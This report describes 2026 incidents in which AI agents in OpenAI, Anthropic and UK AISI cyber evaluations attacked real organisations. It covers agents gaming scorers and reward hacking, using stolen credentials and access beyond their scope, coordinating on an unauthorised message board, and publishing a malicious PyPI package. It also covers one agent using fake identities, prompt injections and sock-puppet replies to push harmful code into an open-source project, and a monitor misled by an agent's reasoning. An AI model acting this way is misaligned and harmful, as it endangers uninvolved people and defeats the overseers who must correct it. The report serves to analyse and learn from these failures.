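The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere in its systems. It initially denied all outside network access to the containers in its research environment and later removed the package server from that environment. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster and its storage.

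The research model took longer to shut down. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work on its family of models and locked away the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model that had driven the breach and of models derived from it. Staff had missed one version from the same family, which was still in light use. OpenAI found it and shut it down on 29 July.

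## OpenAI and Hugging Face: why the agents took part

None of the exercises OpenAI gave its agents involved Hugging Face. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been stuck on their exercises. They could already produce the right answer by cheating and were looking for a way to stop the scorer from rejecting it. METR and Redwood Research inferred this from about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board.

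The roughly 1,200 agents on that board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Of the roughly 700 that joined the attack, about 95% ran the internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares do not show how likely each model was to join the attack, because METR does not say how many agents OpenAI launched with each.

No more than about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the board. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

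### One agent's path from its task to the attack

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had to exploit a flaw in a program that unpacks compressed data. It concluded that the flaw could never lead to the flag, because the program discards the faulty step's output unused.

The agent had meanwhile been searching the package server for anything that might help it cheat. It found that it could create folders there and that many other agents were using the same server. Late on 8 July, about seven hours after creating its first folder, it realised that a folder's name could carry a message and posted a request for ideas. It did not know that other agents had opened a smaller board about five hours earlier.

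The request was a few clipped words that an outsider could hardly have understood, but other agents understood such messages at once. METR suspects they could fill in the context because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

In an early message, one agent suggested that ExploitGym generates its flags with a formula that agents could reproduce from public information. Another agent later extracted the real flag from its own target and found that it matched the formula's result. According to METR, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. But they believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained this way, so they kept looking for a way to make the cheat pass.

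On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at CyberGym, which shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each request for access, so the agent asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. METR believes this question started the search that led to the attack.

At about the same time, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c took up the search for credentials and found some that worked. The next day, it made a Hugging Face worker expose its secrets, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join.

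PHASEONE10841's successor gave some of the agents assignments. It hoped that Hugging Face's network hosted the programs that the agents had to attack in their exercises, so that they could swap in easier versions. METR could not determine why some agents thought it might. When the agents assigned to investigate this found no connection, the successor apparently lost interest in the attack.

### The check that the agents feared

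The agents had good reason to think that a computed flag would fail. Their prompt required them to use the assigned flaw. Once online, some of them read the ExploitGym paper, which describes capturing the flag as "necessary but not sufficient" because an AI judge also checks how the agent got it.

The agents came to use the word "poisoned" for an agent that had seen its own flag, because they expected the judge to find the flag in that agent's transcript before any proper exploit. Some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

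OpenAI's version of the test had no judge, so any agent could have submitted its computed flag and passed. OpenAI found that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, and that these further attacks did not improve their scores.

If the agents had known how OpenAI scored them, many would probably have submitted their flags and stopped. There might then have been no breach, but OpenAI would have recorded many false successes. A judge is a sensible way to catch such cheating, but when a task was impossible, the prospect of a judge ruled out simply submitting the flag and left the agent only more ambitious ways to cheat.

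### How the agents worked together

In the first hours, agents mainly used the board to help one another look for valid solutions. OpenAI had not authorised this cooperation either, but the agents were still trying to solve the exercise. By 10 July, most messages were about how to get a cheat past the scorer.

Some agents built easier versions of their target programs and tried to get the test to load them. Others tried to learn how the scorer worked, or to interfere with it. Some altered parts of their own records to fool the scorer. METR found such changes in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of them were small tests. By the end of 13 July, the agents had not found a general way past the check they imagined.

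PHASEONE10841's successor did much of the organising. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. METR examined 30 agents chosen at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the successor.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait, or announce a plan and invite vetoes. In one team, a file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy, but announced a countdown before replacing the file so the others could object. Another agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

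On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them. Nineteen agents published keys and signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents got in one another's way too. OpenAI quotes a message in which one agent complained that another's programs on Hugging Face's workers were blocking its own and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. Agents also drew confident conclusions from little evidence. When their containers began to restart unexpectedly, one agent wrongly predicted when the next restarts would happen and told a whole team to prepare.

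In the most surprising case of cooperation, one agent volunteered for a test that might crash its container and would probably ruin its own task. It promised to report back, but its transcript ends just after the test. Other agents waited about ten minutes, then warned everyone not to repeat it.

Recruiters looked for agents that were near the end of their budgets, and pressed the reluctant ones. They also persuaded one agent with a very large budget left. It objected that it would lose its chance of passing, but it had already seen its flag and expected to fail anyway, so it gave in: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent had proposed a way for agents to collect information about the scorer as their runs ended. It withdrew from its own experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because the risk to its task seemed too high.

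METR thinks the board let agents do things that even a long-running agent could not have done alone. Some experiments required one agent to end its run while another stayed to learn from the result. But METR found it hard to judge how much of the other coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

To study motives, METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. An agent could receive several tags:

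| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

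METR barely had time to check these tags and warns that they may contain errors. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. A fair number of mistakes might erase the small gap between the top two motives, but probably not the large gap between information about the scorer and helping peers.

The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60% it was understanding the scorer or getting its source code, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' attempts. These motives were often hard to separate. For example, a record of an earlier attempt might contain a working exploit and might also show how the scorer had treated that attempt.

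In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, METR's Ajeya Cotra concludes from the investigation that most of the agents were trying to learn about the scorer so that they could undermine it. Cotra had expected to find that they were after answer keys.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on stealing solutions as a motive. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". In the shorter summary it published the same day, OpenAI calls this "a primary driver" of the incident. But it also explains there that most of the agents already had the right flag and feared it would not be enough.

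METR's account fits the order of events better. An agent has no need to steal a flag it can compute, and an impossible task has no proper solution to steal. Still, 89 of the 100 agents showed interest in solutions or earlier attempts, and some may have hoped to find a working exploit that would satisfy the judge. The five challenge-related datasets that the agents opened at Hugging Face fit both accounts.

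Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The first agent to run code on Hugging Face's systems hoped to find hidden records of its own task. It added, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." METR describes the agents as broadly hoping to find something interesting to share with the board.

The agents found little that helped them trick the scorer. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All 11 agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

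### Awareness and restraint

The agents did not mistake Hugging Face for part of their exercise. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this and found that agents often described their own or other agents' behaviour as unintended, but found no agent that decided the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

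A few agents held back. One worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and decided to stay out of the attack altogether. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key that way, on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials.

In another case, an agent discovered that the launchpad held credentials for sending email. It considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a restricted dataset, but worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. It complied when another agent vetoed the email, and identified that agent as 38148C. This was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first worker reveal its secrets. If so, 38148C had been willing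 to break into a company's computers but objected to emailing one of its users.

Agents sometimes misled people without hesitation. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code as temporary diagnostics. Such cases were rare in the transcripts, and METR found far more reasoning about how to get past automated checks.

No agent alerted a human. METR searched all of its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." No person was following that agent's run, but even the agents that raised the problem did not look for another way to report it. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

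METR concludes that ethical concerns seldom changed what the agents did. Agents rarely refused to join, which supports this conclusion.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Some of the evidence for these causes is strong, but much of it is correlational.

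**Impossible tasks.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, at most about 15 of the other 700 were discussed there.

This is a very strong correlation, but an agent that solves its task stops working, so agents with unsolved tasks may simply have had longer to find the board. In the transcripts, however, agents conclude that their tasks are impossible and then look for ways to cheat, which makes a causal link more convincing. METR adds that the subject of the test steered agents towards the package server. An agent trying to exploit a piece of software often has reason to download another version of it.

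**Persistence.** OpenAI trained the research model to be highly persistent and reports that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. OpenAI allowed them different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. Agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board.

As OpenAI presents it, this is also a correlation. The company does not say that it assigned the amounts at random, which would have made this closer to an experiment. Even then, the result would have more than one explanation. OpenAI believes that agents turned to riskier methods as they kept failing. But an agent that runs for days also has more chances to come across the board, even if it has not become more willing to break rules.

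Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns good scores, including any cheating that the scorer misses. When OpenAI reviewed its past training, it found examples where cheating had been rewarded this way.

In one example, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing setup, reached the original and copied it into its answer. The agent had briefly asked itself whether this was allowed before concluding, "We just need solve. Fine." It received a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator powers and used them to change the time, and training rewarded this too.

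Both agents could have learned the wrong behavior without being malicious. The task with the post resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, because the tools provided could not do what the instructions required. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but admits it cannot guarantee that every problem in its training has an intended solution.

OpenAI then used AI monitors to search the records of a training run that contributed to the research model. The monitors found that agents probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits more often as training went on. The rewards plausibly caused this rise and made the later hacking more likely. But the link between the rise and the attack is again a correlation, and OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". A firmer test would compare the model with one trained without those rewards.

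Like the research model, GPT-5.6 Sol was inclined to cheat. According to Fortune (2026), METR had found that the model tried to cheat on its tests so often that METR could not confidently assess the model's abilities.

**Communication and peer influence.** OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to collaborating without it. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it. The research model may also have learned directly from using the earlier message board.

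Once agents were in contact, they could talk one another out of their doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. While it paused, another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training in collaboration might explain why agents treated such messages as instructions. But only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's analysis had an assignment or a division of labour among their motives, so most seem to have joined without being told to.

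OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The attack was unusual in scale, but the conditions and behavior that led to it had appeared before. In May, persistent agents with tasks they could not complete had searched for files and left messages for one another on the package server. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since then.

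OpenAI's preliminary experiment with its commercial harness and instructions is the closest thing to a direct test of a cause. OpenAI changed the agents' conditions and measured a large drop in attacks on infrastructure, which suggests that the sparse setup used in research was part of the cause. The experiment does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions.

Researchers could test the other explanations similarly, for example by removing the impossible tasks or by giving agents credit for reporting them. They cannot currently run these tests on the model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI told METR that it had closed access to that model, even for its own researchers.

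## Anthropic: models told they were in a simulation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which AI agents attacked real companies during hacking tests. Anthropic had wrongly told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and for most of each run they treated the companies as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knew that the company they attacked, Hugging Face, was real and outside their exercise.

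In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which the company published on 9 September, is much more critical of the models. It also adds a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

### The open connection

The test environments came from Irregular, one of the outside companies that build and help run Anthropic's hacking tests. Some machines in those environments had a live internet connection because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic did not explain in its disclosure what each company had assumed, and neither noticed the connection until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in late July. Irregular thanked Anthropic for its transparency in a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and both companies said they were still investigating.

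Each agent worked alone on a capture-the-flag exercise for about 10 to 34 hours. The prompts set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks its agents would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's did not need a zero-day to get out. They broke into the companies with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

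### Claude Opus 4.7: a real company with the target's name

Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. Irregular had given the fictional company a name that a real company also used. In four runs, the agent failed to get what it needed from the intended target, searched more widely and found the real company's website.

In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent first spent about 1,800 actions on the right target. When it found the other site, it immediately recognised that the site was real, and it later described the 433 people in the database as real users. But it reasoned that the site must be part of the exercise, because the site had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network.

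The agent downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted an account. It lost access when the company's server stopped responding. The agents in the other three runs also eventually realised they were attacking a real system, but none stopped for that reason.

In July, Anthropic called this the most serious harm of the three cases and reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. It did not mention the deletion until September.

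### Claude Mythos 5: a harmful package on a public registry

Mythos 5 had to hack another fictional company. It found setup instructions for the company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package did not exist, so the agent planned to publish a harmful one under that name and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic considers it plausible that the exercise's designers intended this solution, but is unsure.

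By its 30th action, the agent had found credentials in the exercise that gave it access to the real internet. At action 81, PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups made it suspect that the site was real. It reasoned that, if so, publishing the package would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". Almost immediately, it persuaded itself that the site was not real. It did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them.

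The agent needed a PyPI account to publish anything. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers the agent tried required a phone number. It spent most of the session on this problem. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Few capture-the-flag exercises would require a search for money, but the agent never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

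Fifteen outside systems installed the package and ran its code. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new packages by installing them in sandboxes. One company's scanner leaked its own credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. The agent mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the simulation. It was preparing another harmful package when the session timed out.

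Public records show that the package was available for less time than Anthropic reported. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, found that it appeared on 18 July and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Anthropic reported roughly an hour in July and about 90 minutes in September, then corrected the September figure to less than an hour. Hakan also counted 19 downloads that day through Python's standard installer, which is consistent with 15 systems if some downloaded the package more than once.

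Anthropic credits PyPI's own security systems with removing the package. According to Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a cybersecurity expert in Vienna discovered it and warned others. Both accounts may be right if the expert's warning reached PyPI in time.

### The internal research model: a replica of the whole internet

Anthropic built the third model for research and expects it to be about as capable as Mythos 5. The model attacked its assigned target through a gateway for roughly 470 actions. The target then shut down automatically because the test's designers had set it to run for only 24 hours. The model went looking for the target and ended up on the internet.

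Unlike Mythos 5, this agent ran experiments to find out where it was. It checked a certificate authority's digital fingerprint against the published one, and they matched. But some replies seemed to arrive too fast to have crossed the real internet, and a well-known public storage area was missing. The agent concluded it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

It then scanned about 9,000 targets. It assumed the machines near its original target were there for other competitors in the exercise, but they belonged to unrelated organisations. It compromised one company's application with SQL injection, which slips database commands into an input meant for ordinary text, and with credentials from an exposed debugging page. It downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely.

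Much later, the agent recognised the company's name and realised that the company's cloud account was unrelated to the exercise. It declared the system out of scope and stopped attacking it, without any human telling it to.

### How Anthropic found the cases

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its own disclosure had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic has declined to name the companies.

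The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed an agent could have reached the internet. Anthropic had an AI agent run the search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic noticed them only in August, while it was collecting material for METR. It has not explained why the agent overlooked them.

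Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, which dates from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The agent recognised that it could no longer complete the task and used a command for giving up, but this failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The agent tried to quit seven more times during the run.

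In between, it kept looking for the flag. It reached an outside party's machine, found a password in a file there and gained administrator access. It then collected more credentials, weakened the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the agent used up its budget.

Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gets the order of events slightly wrong, since Anthropic already knew of all four incidents before this search.

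The scan found the four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Milder cases may remain, though, and an AI reviewer can be misled by the reasoning it reads. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because it saw nothing wrong after reading the agent's talk of a simulation. With the chain of thought removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

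### How Anthropic tested what the models believed

The September assessment examines whether the models really mistook the internet for a simulation, and whether they would have stopped if they had known it was real. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and paused them at various points to ask the model questions. In other experiments, they changed something in a transcript and had the model continue from there many times, a method called resampling. They also used interpretability tools, which are meant to describe what a model's internal activity represents.

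None of these methods can settle the question alone. A model may not know why it acted or may not report it honestly, and the wording of a question affected the answers. Resampling does not depend on honest answers, but it usually starts partway through a run, when the agent has already committed to a course of action. AI models graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

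Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the agent had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the real internet but interpreted the same evidence differently during the task.

The agent's answers also changed during the run. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, it acknowledged up to 88% of the time that its actions might affect real systems. That rate had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the average rate rose from 13% to 27%.

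Anthropic reran the agent from just before it committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the agent wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. In one rerun it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

When told outright that the host was live on the public internet, the agent never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the agent stopped when it was certain that the host was real, but not when this was only very likely. A careful person would have stopped at a much lower probability, because the upload could harm strangers and the benefit was a point in a test.

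Reminders of the task's scope had a similar weakness. The agent stopped 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading the reminder.

The interpretability results are much less certain. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, a tool that describes the model's internal state found signs that it represented the environment as real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model privately doubted its own claims.

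**The internal research model** was also biased, though less severely. While deciding whether the internet was real, it read 31% of the evidence as suggesting that it was, compared with 66% when a separate copy saw each piece alone. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. It readily admitted its bias when challenged, which Mythos 5 often did not.

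The model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had praised in July, was partly luck. In reruns from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, the chance of it stopping within 100 actions would be about 43%. But Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and an agent that had firmly decided to continue might never stop.

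In another experiment, Anthropic added instructions that let the agent end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When the agent then found that its target was down, it gave up within four turns in every rerun. The early Opus 4.6 had also been inclined to quit, so a working exit might have prevented at least two of the four incidents.

For **Opus 4.7**, whether it had permission mattered more than whether the company was real. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not.

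In unmodified reruns, the agent engaged the real company's site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding unauthorised access cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading rather than changing anything. An explicit prohibition in the user's message cut the rate to zero. Across the reruns, the agent almost never considered whether it needed permission.

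Anthropic considers Mythos 5's behaviour the most serious of the three. It has examined the January case only briefly and is less concerned about that one, mainly because the agent tried to give up.

### How much did the false statement matter?

An agent that has been told it has no internet access and then loads a real web page can conclude either that the prompt is wrong or that the page is fake. If it trusts the prompt, it will decide that the page is fake. It can then take further evidence that the internet is real as a sign of a more impressive simulation, as Mythos 5 did when it wrote of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

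Training may have encouraged models to guess that they are in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so the guess is usually correct during training. In some training tasks, Mythos 5 used this guess to excuse reckless or dishonest actions. In one, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

All four models received the same false statement, but only Mythos 5 and the internal research model reasoned as if the internet were simulated. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. The early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated in its reasoning, though it usually assumed that the machines it attacked were part of the exercise. The missing scope better explains what both Opus models did. Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the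 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the internet access in those tests was deliberate.

The false statement therefore probably made two of the incidents more likely without being enough to cause them. Anthropic's reruns show what happens when an agent is corrected partway through. To measure the effect of the false statement, researchers would have to run the whole exercise with it and with a true one instead.

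### Newer models and the role of training

Anthropic built simulated versions of these situations to compare its models. In one scenario, the agent had a hacking task that it could solve only by going beyond its stated scope. In another, it did ordinary programming work that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking task | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in programming work |
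|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

By Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in both scenarios. Mythos 5 was the worst in the hacking scenario. All the models would probably do harm less often in practice than they did in that scenario, because an AI auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only when they wrote, correctly, that the environment was fake.

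Anthropic's third scenario was a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face in the OpenAI breach, including a message board. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarded cheating contributed to its breach, although Anthropic tested a different model in a much simpler setting.

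Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it identified one decision that probably made the model worse. It had trained two versions, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. The version without those tasks was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

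Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained Mythos 5 more of them. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches their developers' intentions). It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which it thought might be a sign that more advanced models behave better.

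The September experiments undermine both arguments. The models' reading of the evidence was not reasonable, and the newest model usually did not stop when Anthropic reran the model's decision. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now concludes that the models showed two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. It had seen milder forms of both before, but its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this severe.

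Anthropic still maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. That is very likely true, but poor isolation explains only how the agents could reach real companies, not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that a company was real, or why Mythos 5 spent hundreds of actions looking for a phone number. Anthropic also found no sign that any agent had pursued a goal beyond its task, hidden its actions or worked with other agents, which distinguishes these cases from OpenAI's.

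On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led 21 members of Congress in asking Anthropic for more details. In their letter, quoted in the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), they complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs and asked about possible negligence. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office objected that Anthropic had not said in its reply whether it would guarantee that such incidents could not recur.

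In July, Anthropic promised to release the Mythos 5 transcript within a week. It announced the release in the September assessment, and Hakan says the transcript is 1,022 pages long. The release partly meets the demand for logs, since outsiders can now check Anthropic's account of its most troubling case. Anthropic withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations, but it has agreed to give METR access to them for an independent investigation.

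## UK AI Security Institute: agents given open internet access

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in a second test, for which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it and one other model used that access to act against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to try to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project.

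What the test lacked was a limit on what the agents could do once they were online.

### Two versions of one cyber range

Accounts differ on how many challenges the test involved. AISI's blog post describes a single challenge run 122 times, but also a comparison between an existing cyber range and a new one. The technical report, in a passage Willison quotes, refers to "two of AISI's cyber challenges". According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, these were two versions of the same range, "Doing Life". The test was therefore one evaluation with two closely related challenges.

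AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, of which 43 used Mythos 5, 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and 44 used the other five. Each agent worked in its own virtual machine with standard hacking tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers. The virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. But they did not restrict what the agents did on the internet. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

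The prompt did not specify which uses of the internet were forbidden or rule out social engineering. It did place some things out of scope. In the two most serious runs, both by Mythos 5, these included the intended entry point to the simulated network, because of an error in the prompt.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. The other five models took none, but they averaged only about nine runs each, which is too few to rule out such actions. A model that took unsanctioned actions in one run out of 35, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, would have about a three-in-four chance of taking none in nine runs.

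The technical report numbers the actions. A reader's summary, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), lists seven that match the most serious run:

- research on the maintainers of open-source projects
- hiding the agent's identity behind fake accounts and anonymising services
- a supply-chain attack in several stages
- a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that another AI system will read, in a bug report
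- another hidden prompt injection
- setting up a way to send email without an account
- spear-phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to particular people

In its blog post, AISI instead groups the most significant behaviour from all the runs under four headings:

| Behaviour | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Attempted supply-chain attack | Submitted harmful code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval |
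| Deceiving and targeting people | Sent messages and files to persuade people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code |
| Planting harmful instructions | Hid prompt injections where other AI systems might find and follow them |
| Cooperation between separate runs | Left offers of help, accounts and files that later agents found and used |

According to the same reader's summary, Mythos 5 did not solve the challenge in any run where it took unsanctioned action.

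### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Early on, the agent searched the internet for words associated with the fictional range and happened to find two developers and a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Neither the developers nor the project had any connection with AISI. The agent expected a machine in the simulated network to download and run the project's next release, so it decided that it could get into the range by putting harmful code in that release.

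The agent looked up the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and opened accounts under false names. It then submitted the harmful code hidden in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. It also sent five file transfers from invented senders. Two contained harmful code, and the agent used the other three to urge the maintainer to accept the change and release it. AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened any of the transfers.

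Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the harmful code and posted a public warning. The agent replied that its change was harmless, then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to say the same. According to the technical report's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes between the two comments so that the second would look independent. The first account later thanked the second for its "independent verification". Reuters (2026) identified Demir and checked his story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

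Demir told Reuters that these replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, then stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change. Meanwhile, the agent edited its earlier posts and its code history to make the harmful part look like an accident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent added a new harmful version while claiming to have corrected a mistake. The agent also considered returning under another identity.

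AISI's blog post credits a maintainer with catching the code, but Reuters reported that an outsider, Demir, saw it first. He was browsing open-source projects that week only because more than 20 employers had turned him down for internships and he wanted to improve his portfolio. Projects cannot rely on such chance discoveries. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

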